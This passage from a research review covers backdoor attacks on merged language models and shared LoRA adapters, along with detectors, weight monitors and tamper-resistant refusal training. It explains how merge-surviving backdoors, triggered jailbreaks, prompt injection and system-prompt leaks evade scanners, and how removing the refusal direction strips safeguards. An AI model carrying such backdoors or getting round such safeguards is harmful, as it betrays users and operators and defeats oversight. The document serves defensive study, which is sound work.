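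Researchers tested three defences. Having another language model reword each input reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 40%. A second method, which checked the merged model's output against a clean model during generation, completely stopped the backdoor from producing its fixed word, but accuracy on ordinary hate-speech inputs fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor gave the wrong label instead of a fixed word, about 70% of attacks still succeeded against this method. Fine-tuning the merged model on clean examples and deleting some of its weights had no effect.

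In most of these tests, the language models did much the same job as classifiers, because the correct answer was a short label and the answer the attacker wanted was one word.

### Why earlier attacks failed in a later test

*RogueMerge*, by a team that includes three of the BadMerging researchers, tested Merge Hijacking on merges of more general models, which were versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics, several languages and medicine. The attacker's model produced the target output every time before merging, but the merged models never did.

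The paper attributes the failure partly to how language models write. Each new fragment depends on the ones before it, so a small error early in an answer can change everything that follows. Suppose that merging leaves a 99% chance of getting each fragment the attacker wants. The attack then almost always succeeds if it needs only one fragment, but with 200 fragments the chance is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

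or 13%. The paper gives two further reasons. Earlier attacks didn't prepare for the range of coefficients and other models that a builder might use, and they learned from a narrow set of prompts.

Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, because the target output in this backdoor test was only a short web address. If the address is five fragments long, the model's chance of getting each one right would have to fall to about 40% for the attack to succeed only 1% of the time. Merging must therefore have badly weakened the backdoor from the first fragment.

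Interference from the other models may explain more. Yuan and colleagues trained each model on 500 examples of a narrow task, so the clean models probably changed little and left the backdoor mostly intact. Models trained for broad skills are likely to change more. Dilution is a less likely explanation, since Merge Hijacking's main test gave each model a third of the merge and *RogueMerge* treats coefficients of 0.25 to 0.4 as normal. Neither paper tested how much the other models' training matters. The *RogueMerge* team may also have missed the best settings for Yuan and colleagues' attack.

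### What RogueMerge achieved

*RogueMerge* then introduced an attack designed to survive merging and tested it with six merging methods and more than 170 merged models. The tests covered four harmful effects: an ordinary backdoor, greater susceptibility to jailbreaking, prompt injection (text hidden in the input replaces the user's instructions), and revealing the system prompt (the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model). Only the backdoor needed a trigger.

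The table shows success rates averaged over four of the merging methods. "Similar" prompts resemble those the attacker trained on, and "different" prompts come from other sources or tasks. LoBAM is the attack by Yin and colleagues that amplifies the malicious part of an adapter.

| Effect and prompts | Clean merge | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, similar | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 100% |
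| Backdoor, different | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreaking, similar | 2% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 77.3% |
| Jailbreaking, different | 27% | 53.5% | 40.8% | 68.3% |
| Prompt injection, similar | 29.5% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| Prompt injection, different | 34.6% | 44.4% | 42% | 47.3% |
| Revealing the system prompt, similar | 7.8% | 39.8% | 16.3% | 78% |
| Revealing the system prompt, different | 8% | 39.4% | 20.6% | 78.9% |

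According to the paper's summary, the attack raises success from 20% to 100% for backdoors and from 20% to 80% for jailbreaking. Those figures are for similar prompts, on which the best earlier attack did worst. On different prompts, which include jailbreaks written by real users, the attack succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% for LoBAM. Because 27% of these prompts already worked on clean merges, the attack added only about 41 percentage points.

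The effect on prompt injection was modest. The researchers think this is because a model has to carry out the injected task correctly for the attack to count as a success, and Llama 3 8B often couldn't. With Qwen 2.5 7B, which is better at such tasks, the success rate rose to about 57%, compared with 34% to 43.5% in a clean merge.

One malicious contributor was usually enough to jailbreak the merged model, even though these merges also contained a model trained specifically for safety. Backdoors also worked on newer models, succeeding 79% of the time on Qwen3 and 100% on Granite 3.3 8B, and jailbreaking succeeded about 80% of the time on both.

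### RogueMerge against defences

Some defences limit the size of a contributor's weight changes, because an attacker may need unusually large changes. The strictest limit tested stopped the backdoor completely, and a medium one reduced its success rate from 99.3% to 40.5%. Limits also cut jailbreaking from 69.8% to between 29.5% and 46.5%, but did little against the other two effects.

Whether the loss of ability from a limit is prohibitive, as the paper says, depends on the comparison. The paper scores each merged model's ability as a percentage of the base model's. The backdoored merge scored 132% without a limit, 123% with the medium limit and 112% with the strictest. A clean merge without a limit also scored 123%, so a builder using the medium limit could have reduced the backdoor by more than half and still had a model as capable as the one they expected. The strictest limit left the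 model 11 points below that clean merge. The paper doesn't report how much a limit would reduce a clean merge's ability, which is what matters to a builder who doesn't know whether anyone is attacking.

Fine-tuning the attacker's model on clean examples before merging reduced jailbreaking to 58.3% and barely changed the other effects. Distillation, which here meant training the model to imitate a smaller one, cut the backdoor's success rate to 59.8% but also had little other effect. The researchers also tested deleting the weights most closely linked to each attack. They describe the reductions as slight, which is true for prompt injection and jailbreaking, but the rate at which merged models revealed their system prompts fell from 78% to 37.3%, with almost no loss of ability.

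Detection worked less well. The malicious task vector's direction was no more unusual than those of the benign ones, and a backdoor scanner gave the vector a score of 0.38, far below the alarm threshold of 0.85. A second tool for finding triggers also failed.

A builder could also attack the model before using it. This should reveal the effects that have no trigger, since the builder would see the same high success rates as the attacker. The researchers made those effects depend on a trigger as well. Without the trigger, the attacker's model behaved almost exactly like a clean one before merging, and the merged model's success rates stayed within 3.5 points of a clean merge. With the trigger, the attacks worked about as well as they had when no trigger was needed.

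Testing each model separately may not be enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of models altered by an attacker mostly refused harmful requests on their own, but gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of them once merged. Merges of the unaltered models gave harmful answers to 1.9% to 24.0%.

The people who designed the attack ran all of the defence tests, and they mostly tried one defence at a time. Limiting large changes worked best against the backdoor, and deleting suspicious weights worked best against revealing system prompts, so a builder might protect against more by combining defences than by using either alone.

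### Backdoors in shared adapters

An attacker can avoid the difficulties of merging by sharing an adapter. If a user attaches only that adapter to a model and applies it at full strength, the backdoor isn't diluted and other contributors' weights don't interfere with it.

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in two adapters for Llama 2 7B, one for programming and one for mathematics. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. It worked on 85% of questions with the programming adapter and 92.5% with the mathematics adapter. Another made answers about Joe Biden more negative, reducing their average positivity from 73 to 30 out of 100 with the programming adapter.

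The backdoored adapters remained useful. On a mathematics test, the base model scored 27.7% alone, 30.2% with a clean adapter, and 29.3% and 29.9% with the backdoored versions. In programming, one backdoored adapter scored slightly higher than the clean one and the other slightly lower. The skill and the backdoor seemed partly separate. When the researchers removed one component of the mathematics adapter, the Amazon backdoor's success rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, but the mathematics score didn't fall.

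Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker could add a backdoor to an adapter without retraining it. A later version of their work, *LoRATK*, develops this into a way to spread backdoors widely. The attacker trains one backdoor and combines it with many useful adapters that other people have shared.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of attacks on fine-tuned models under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. Some direct weight-editing attacks worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern ones. One backdoor failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although others had reported that it transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models.

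### How realistic are the attacks?

Almost all the evidence on merged language models comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. People merge models of that size, but nobody knows whether the attacks get easier or harder in much larger ones. The survey by Li and colleagues found differences between models, which is a reason not to guess how larger ones would behave.

The merges in *RogueMerge* were also small, covering at most five tasks, and the jailbreaking success rate fell from 88% to 63.8% as the researchers added tasks. The researchers say builders rarely use coefficients as low as 0.1, because each model would then contribute too little. That is reasonable when each model supplies a different skill, but not when they all share a task, as in Pawlak and colleagues' ten-model merges. A language-model backdoor might fade in such a merge.

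The attacker also has to guess which base model the builder will use. In one test, the attacker had prepared for the original Llama 3, but the builder's clean models came from a version with extra pre-training on astronomy. The backdoor still worked 84.3% of the time, and jailbreaking was as successful as before. An attacker who chooses a popular base model therefore doesn't need an exact match.

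Getting a builder to choose the malicious model may be harder. Some attacks fail at this step because they make the model worse. On the attacker's own task, a clean model scored 226% of the base model's score, but a model with LoBAM's backdoor scored only 71%. Merge Hijacking's models scored between 161% and 179%, better than the base model but clearly worse than the clean one. RogueMerge's scored between 221% and 234%, so a builder comparing test results would have no reason to reject them.

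They also made the merged models slightly better than clean merges, because the researchers had trained them to combine well with other models. A builder who tries many candidates and keeps whichever raises test scores most, as Ilharco and colleagues did, could therefore choose the attacker's model. Builders already use models from strangers. *RogueMerge* mentions a Japanese mathematics model that another team made by merging community models from Hugging Face. But an attacker's upload would be one of millions there. None of these experiments measures how often builders choose models from unknown accounts, which may be the biggest gap in the case that the threat is practical.

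The attacker also needs a reason to target a merge, since someone who only wants answers to harmful questions can download a model without safeguards. The attack makes more sense if the builder will run the merged model as a public service, give it private instructions or let it act on other people's data. Such an operator can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. *RogueMerge* left these filters out of its tests because they address the later misuse rather than the malicious weights. Its success rates therefore apply to a model with no other protection.

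Nobody has publicly confirmed a case outside a laboratory of a planted backdoor surviving a merge of language models. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and a builder might mistake one strange answer for an ordinary error. But merging with any less cautious model can remove refusals even without an attacker, so builders are probably more likely to encounter that problem first.

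## Can a downloaded or merged model be checked or repaired?

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can run it and inspect all its weights, but usually can't see the data or the training that produced it. A malicious publisher can lie in the model's description, so the downloader has to judge the model by its behaviour and weights.

### Testing without knowing the trigger

A test reveals a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger or something close to it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains why guessing won't work. Language models split text into fragments called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A trigger of four tokens is therefore one of

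50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸

possible sequences. A computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 200,000 years to try them all.

A tester may not need the exact trigger phrase to detect a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a behavioural test for adapters that can work with inputs near the trigger, but the tester has to choose those inputs without knowing the trigger. Other methods start with an arbitrary input and adjust it step by step to make the model's output more suspicious. In a public competition that Khilar summarises, such searches found about 16% of the hidden triggers, roughly as many as picking random sentences did. A later method, which checks for a trigger's unusual effect on the model's attention, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Running a suspect model can therefore expose some backdoors,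 but a clean result is weak evidence that there are none.

### Comparing a model with its base

A downloader who has a trusted copy of the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the task vector. The part of the task vector for a single weight matrix is written ΔW. If fine-tuning planted a backdoor, the task vector contains traces of it, whatever the trigger is. But the subtraction cancels any weakness that was already in the base model, because both models have it. In a BadMerging attack, the task vector therefore shows what the attacker added but not the flaw that the trigger exploits.

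Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference to monitor a model while it runs. They split each ΔW into rank-one pieces and take the directions of the largest ones, which they assume correspond to the main behaviours fine-tuning added. The monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. When an input produces a value outside that range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include the new value. An operator who ignores the first alarm may therefore not get a second one for the same trigger.

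In tests on language models with backdoors that switched off refusals, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered replies in eight of nine set-ups. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger contained words common in the ordinary conversations used to set the range. It did much better when the test was repeated with different trigger words. The monitor also wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.70% of ordinary inputs, so a service with 100,000 requests a day would get between 70 and 700 false alarms daily.

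The false alarm rate depends on how much ordinary traffic the monitor has seen. Suppose it has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and another arrives. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n, and the same holds for the lowest value. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

2t/n

For 1,000 directions, the limit on the false alarm rate is 20% after 10,000 inputs and 0.2% after a million. This assumes that ordinary inputs stay similar over time. If users start asking about something new, false alarms will probably rise.

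In one comparison, access to the weights made attacks much easier to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor and an existing detector that uses only inputs and outputs on five backdoored models. With false alarms at or below 2%, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of the attacks on each model, while the older detector caught between 0.3% and 32%. The older detector had done better in its developers' tests, which used shorter and simpler prompts. When they analysed the weights without subtracting the trusted base, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

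A monitor warns when someone uses the trigger, which may be too late. To audit a model before use, Zhong and Raghunathan looked at which of a million stored conversations produced the most extreme values. This revealed undocumented priorities in the fine-tuning of three popular models, such as writing prompts for an image generator. They note that the audit can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the stored conversations. The audit can also miss ordinary training. Political text made up 1.7% to 3.7% of one model's fine-tuning data, but none of that model's directions matched it.

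Khilar tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method scores how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores mean little by themselves because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens; the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models. For example, a token that scores 9 in the suspect model is only half a standard deviation above normal if its clean scores average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A token that scores only 4 is much more suspicious if its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because it is then six standard deviations above normal.

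For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models of about 360 million parameters each, the token that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. The method first raised false alarms on two of six clean models, then on none after Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size. But with only six clean models, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The task was also artificial, and an attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor.

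A method can also detect traces of a backdoor without finding the weights that make it work. Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its base value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A builder who reset the weights it flagged would have a model that passed the scan but still had its backdoor.

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can build backdoors into certain networks that no efficient inspection of the weights can find, so no efficient scanner can work on every possible model. Khilar notes that these proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly, and cites an argument that backdoors taught by fine-tuning are easier to uncover.

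### Detectors for adapters

An adapter is already a weight difference, so a detector can examine it without the base model. Researchers who train enough clean and backdoored adapters can also train a classifier to tell the two apart.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters for detecting backdoors. Their detector was 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack in its training data. Earlier detectors, which mostly examine how a model responds to inputs, scored between 50% and 88% on a classification task, and the one that also applied to text generation scored 51% there. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed backdoors together, so if half of the test adapters are clean, a detector with 99% accuracy could wrongly flag up to 2% of the clean ones.

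The detector did much worse on kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one kind and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations, and guessing would give about 50%. Training on three kinds of attack, together with changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. On one unfamiliar type of adapter, the detector rated every backdoored example as less suspicious than every clean one.

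Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker can't escape detection without badly damaging the adapter, and many of their tests support this. In one test, however, about 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection while ordinary accuracy stayed at 97% and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average.

Simpler detectors can do as well on familiar attacks. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each adapter in 20 numbers. Several measure how much of the weight change is concentrated in its largest rank-one piece. If the pieces have sizes 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 80% of the total, whereas with sizes 4, 3 and 3 it makes up 40%. A backdoor is often one simple link from a trigger to a response, which might make the weight change more concentrated.

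Their detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. With only 50 clean adapters per model, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. The clean test adapters came from datasets that were also in the calibration data, neither kind of trigger was new, and the researchers assumed an attacker who does not try to avoid detection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters in its own set, using little more than the size of the weight changes.

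A detector that scores perfectly on a researcher's own collection of adapters may do worse on the varied adapters people share. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also produces anomalies in the weights, so an anomaly doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Khilar cites a detector whose score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (chance is 0.5) on one with 7 billion. *Z-PEFT* (2026) tries to detect new attacks by summarising each attention component separately, so that the detector is less likely to memorise the patterns of particular attacks.

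Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, according to Sun and colleagues. Suppose ten of 10,000 adapters have backdoors, and a detector finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 110 adapters, and only one in 11 of those would have a backdoor. The detector would still help a site that can examine 110 adapters closely but not 10,000, though a flag alone would be a poor reason to ban an account.

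### Merging as a cure

Merging weakens most ordinary backdoors, so a builder could deliberately merge a suspect model with others. Arora and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Here's a Free Lunch*. According to Pawlak and colleagues' summary of that paper, merging several backdoored models can sometimes cancel all of the backdoors, so the builder may not need to know which models are clean.

Merging models to dilute their backdoors works only if the backdoors are different. If ten models in a plain average all carry the same backdoor, their contributions add up and it survives in full. An attacker could try to arrange this by publishing several models under different names. The other models must also be compatible with the suspect one, and the suspect model's coefficient in the merge must be small enough.

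Even under these conditions, the method fails if the trigger exploits the base model, because such a trigger can work on merges that contain only clean models. Pawlak and colleagues found that the trigger stayed effective however many clean models for other tasks they added. Merging can therefore remove a careless attacker's backdoor, but it does not reliably remove one designed to survive merging.

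Mixing in the original weights and then fine-tuning on clean examples may work better. Sun and colleagues tried this on one backdoored adapter for judging film reviews. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they measured without an attack, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Fine-tuning alone reduced the rate to 9.8% but lowered accuracy by three points. However, the backdoor was simple and not designed to resist this treatment, whereas RogueMerge's attacks mostly did resist it.

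### Resetting suspicious weights

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, try to remove the harmful part of a task vector during merging. They use masks, which mark each weight to be kept or reset. For example, a mask that resets the second weight changes the task vector (0.20, 0.30, −0.10, 0.40) to (0.20, 0, −0.10, 0.40), returning that weight to its value in the base model.

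One mask is meant to find weights where the tasks interfere. The other is meant to find weights that a backdoor might use, which is difficult because the builder doesn't know the trigger. As a substitute for the trigger, Yang and colleagues compute an artificial disturbance that changes the merged model's answers. They assume that weights that strongly affect the model's response to this disturbance also matter for the real trigger. The method alternates between the two masks and needs example images but no labels.

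They merged image classifiers for six tasks and compared the result with that of the most accurate ordinary merging method. When two of the six models had backdoors, the average attack success rate on those two tasks fell from 70.8% to 64.5%. It was still 85.6% on one of them, classifying satellite images by land use. When four models had backdoors, the average on the four tasks fell from 44.5% to 34.0%. Accuracy across all six tasks fell by less than one point in both cases. Adding BadMerging raised the average attack success rate by about one point at most. A builder who relied on the method would therefore lose little accuracy but would still have a model with working backdoors.

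These percentages have a high baseline because the triggers also fooled clean models. Separate clean models for the six tasks had an average attack success rate of 24.8%. In another test, Yang and colleagues merged two backdoored models with six clean ones, including an extra clean model for each of the two affected tasks. Plain averaging then gave 29.5%, and their method gave 24.5%, about the same as the clean models. Without the extra clean models, their method had given 35.8%. A second, independent model for the same task apparently helped more than the masks did, and a builder can often find one.

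### Subtracting a harmless backdoor

Backdoor vectors from different attacks resemble each other, and Pawlak and colleagues turned this into a defence. The defender trains one clean model and one with a harmless backdoor of their own, such as a white square in the corner of an image. The difference between the two is a known backdoor vector, and the defender subtracts it from the merged model:

defended weights = merged weights − λ × (known backdoor vector)

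Subtracting a known backdoor vector from a model also removes some of an unknown backdoor vector if the two point partly in the same direction. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target or data.

The table shows the results for one bad model averaged with nine clean ones. The two right-hand columns use different harmless triggers for the known vector.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | White square | Other harmless trigger |
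|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.01% | 66.83% | 65.26% |
| BadMerging combined vector, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.83% | 99.89% |
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.29% | 20.65% | 16.56% |
| BadMerging combined vector, CIFAR100 | 97.21% | 94.69% | 89.21% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than half a point. Subtracting more of the known vector reduced BadMerging's success rate on ImageNet100 to 50.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

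Geometry helps to explain why so much of the attack remains. The backdoor vectors of the two kinds of attack had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 on ImageNet100. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, subtracting the best possible multiple of one from the other still leaves a share of its length equal to

√(1 − c²) = √(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 0.74

so about three quarters of the unknown vector's length survives. Length is only a rough guide to how well a backdoor works, but the subtraction clearly can't remove the parts that are specific to one attack.

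A backdoor works only if its trigger raises the target label's score enough for that label to win, which explains the result for the combined vector. Suppose the label needs 4 extra points and the subtraction takes away 1.5. A trigger that added 5 points now adds 3.5 and fails, but one that added 12 now adds 10.5 and still succeeds. An attacker can therefore overcome the defence by making the backdoor stronger than necessary, which the combined vectors already do.

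Pawlak and colleagues tested the defence only on image models, and it works only to the extent that the unknown attack resembles the known one. In their list of limitations they call it a simple baseline, which fits these results better than the description in their summary, where they call it effective against entirely unknown threats.

### Restoring lost refusals

Repairing refusals is easier than removing a backdoor, because the owner knows what is missing and can test for it. For example, averaging a chat model with a medical model that never had refusal training halves the safety delta, τ_safety, and adding ½τ_safety restores it to full strength.

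Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed this kind of repair in 2024, adding a safety vector to models that had lost refusals during fine-tuning. *Safety Arithmetic*, from the same year, instead subtracted a vector for harmful behaviour from the weights and adjusted the model's activations while it ran. Later methods such as LSSF and SafeMERGE change the model more selectively.

Like an attacker, the owner has only an estimate of the safety delta, so adding it may impair the model's medical skills. Too large a coefficient could also make the model refuse harmless questions, a problem in medicine because people often have good reasons to ask about poisons and overdoses. So the owner should test the repaired model on both harmful and harmless requests.

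Restoring a model's refusals probably won't remove a backdoor, because ordinary safety training doesn't include the attacker's trigger. Repair also doesn't work against an owner who wants a model without refusals. If someone else publishes a version with a safety delta added, that owner can keep using the old file or subtract the delta.

### Proof of origin

A downloader can avoid some of these problems by checking where a model came from. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes a model's hash, a downloader can calculate the hash of their own copy and check that the two match, which confirms that they have the file the developer released. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model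 and the hash.

The developer can sign the hash of the model file with a secret key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. An attacker who takes over the download page can't sign a replacement without the secret key. The downloader still has to know that the public key belongs to the developer.

Neither check shows that the weights are safe. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will also sign the result. A signature mainly helps people hold a known publisher responsible, which deters a company more than an anonymous account.

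The original developer's hash also can't be used to verify modified copies, including the many quantized copies that other people make, because quantizing a model changes its file. The cautious option is to download the signed original and quantize it oneself.

For a merged model, a record of origin would list the base model, each contributor's file with its hash, the merging method and the coefficients. Merging is arithmetic, so anyone with the record and the files can repeat it and check that they get the same weights, apart from small rounding errors. That would expose a builder who secretly added something. Training is much harder to check because repeating it requires the data and a lot of computing power. Even honest runs on the same task end with quite different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove cheating.

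A record is also useful if someone discovers a backdoor later. Suppose a builder merged ten models by plain task arithmetic and then learns that one contributor was malicious. If the record gives that contributor's task vector τₐ and coefficient λₐ, the builder can calculate

merged weights − λₐτₐ

and get exactly the merge without that contributor. With methods such as TIES-Merging, where each contribution depends on the others, they would have to run the merge again from the remaining files. In either case, a trigger that exploits the base model may still work.

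## Can open weights be made to resist the removal of safeguards?

Whoever holds a model's weights can change them to any other values. Suppose θ_D is a defended model and θ_U is a version of it that never refuses. The difference between them,

Δ = θ_U − θ_D

always exists, and adding it to the defended weights removes the defence. No training method can block that addition, but it can make a suitable Δ harder to find. Tamper resistance is how much effort this takes. An attacker can pay in computing, data, skill or damage to the model's other abilities.

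Safeguards don't need to withstand an attacker with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, because that attacker doesn't need the defended one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore assume an attacker with far fewer resources. Getting around the safeguards can take almost no effort if the developer has already published an unprotected version of the same model. Tamirisa and colleagues also point out that overwriting the weights with random noise would make them very tamper-resistant, but the model would be useless.

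### What a claim of resistance has to include

A developer who calls a model tamper-resistant should say which edits it resists, what resources the attacker had, and how useful the model was before and after the attack. Leaving out any of these can make a weak defence look strong.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth forces the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. One of the defences, latent adversarial training, trains a model while disturbing its activations. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced the average score over the five attacks from 0.50 to 0.35. But the most successful attack scored 0.86 with the defence and 0.85 without it, so the defence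 gave no protection against an attacker who tries all five and keeps the best result.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the same method reduced the harm score to 0.003, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests. To avoid rating a defence highly when the model has stopped working, Brugere and colleagues multiply three numbers: one minus the harm score, the share of general knowledge the model keeps, and the worst of its scores for coherence, answering the question and accepting harmless requests.

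Tests of a defence must also let the attacker adapt to it. One recent method plants a strong false signal in the model, so that an attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds and removes a decoy. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), attackers who estimated the direction again on the defended model brought the success rate back up to 65%, which a test using only the original attack would have missed.

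### Spreading refusal through the model

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, which may partly explain why a single direction controls refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how the first word of a refusal affects what the model learns. Each training example pushes the model's final activations towards the direction that represents the correct first word. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I'm sorry", these examples all push the activations in the same direction.

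Labunets measures how spread out these pushes are with a quantity called stable rank, which is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. For the first words themselves, it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common word)

The result is 1 if all the refusals start with the same word, 1.25 if 80% of them do, and 10 if ten different words are equally common. In experiments on a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings were associated with more widely spread activations, and removing one direction was then less effective at disabling refusal. These experiments covered only one small model, but developers could easily vary the first words of the training examples.

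In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on refusals to 4,289 harmful requests and on 5,711 ordinary examples. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. The researchers then looked for the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent.

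| Model | Refusals after the edit, original model | Refusals after the edit, retrained model | Retrained model's knowledge score, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

The edit also did more damage to two of the retrained models, which makes them less useful to an attacker. It lowered their scores on the knowledge test by about 5 points, compared with less than 2 for the original models. The retraining itself lowered scores by up to 1.3 points.

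These refusal rates may be too high. The judge labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, so a model that gave its bland overview and then stopped would probably count as having refused. It is also unclear which part of the new refusals helped. The retrained models learned varied openings as well as longer answers, because an overview of phishing starts with different words from an overview of shoplifting. Labunets' explanation implies that the openings helped rather than the length, but the experiment by Abu Shairah and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

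In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) make a model learn refusal more than once. They first identify the neurons (individual units in the network) that matter most for refusal. They then train the model further on pairs of good and bad answers, switching these neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, so that the model has to relearn refusal using others. At the end they switch the original neurons back on, and the model has both the old mechanism and the new one.

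They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and scored replies from 0 to 1 for how much convincing harmful detail they contained. After the refusal direction was removed, the undefended models scored between 0.57 and 0.80. Three of the defended models scored 0.05 to 0.09, and the fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.30. The defence also helped against the attacks it was designed for, which disable refusal neurons. Under one such attack, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.71 without the defence and 0.23 with it. The same extra training with no neurons switched off reduced the score only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons reduced it to 0.50, so most of the improvement came from the choice of which neurons to switch off.

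The side effects were mostly small. General knowledge scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points. The defended models refused 1% to 4% of 100 harmless questions containing words like "kill", but their training data included other questions from the same set, which probably lowered the refusal rate. Scores on TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points in all four models. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing the refusal direction lowers scores on this test, so the two results suggest that refusal and truthfulness share some internal mechanisms.

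To see what an informed attacker could do, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let the neuron attack run three times as long. Its scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the undefended models. This is a fairly weak test because the attacker had more time but no new method.

### Hiding the refusal direction

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains the model so that comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests no longer reveals a useful refusal direction. For each request, take the amount of the refusal direction in the activation. If these amounts have means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ for the two kinds of request, their separation is

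d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

With means of 10 and 2 and variances of 2, d is 64/4 = 16, and the two groups hardly overlap. Training might bring the means to 6 and 5, which reduces d to 0.25. Other parts of the training objective reward the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before, so it has to distinguish the two kinds of request in a way that the attacker's comparison doesn't detect.

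On Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the refusal direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. The most successful of the five attacks scored 0.17 against the defended model. INSEP's overall rating averaged 0.80 across all eight models, compared with 0.47 for the undefended models and 0.56 for the best rival defence. Each of the six rival defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

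The researchers designed both the defence and the benchmark, and some of the gap comes from their choices. INSEP was the only method trained to resist the agreeable opening phrase, which was one of the five attacks. The researchers ran the other methods with their published default settings, and a search for better settings raised some ratings by up to 0.32. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the other methods then reached 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86 with default settings.

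A more basic worry is that a model that still refuses the right requests must represent somewhere how they differ from other requests. INSEP hides this difference from a method that compares averages, but a different method might find it. Brugere and colleagues expect attackers to develop such methods, but did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Most of the attacks they did test used requests similar to those in the defence's training data.

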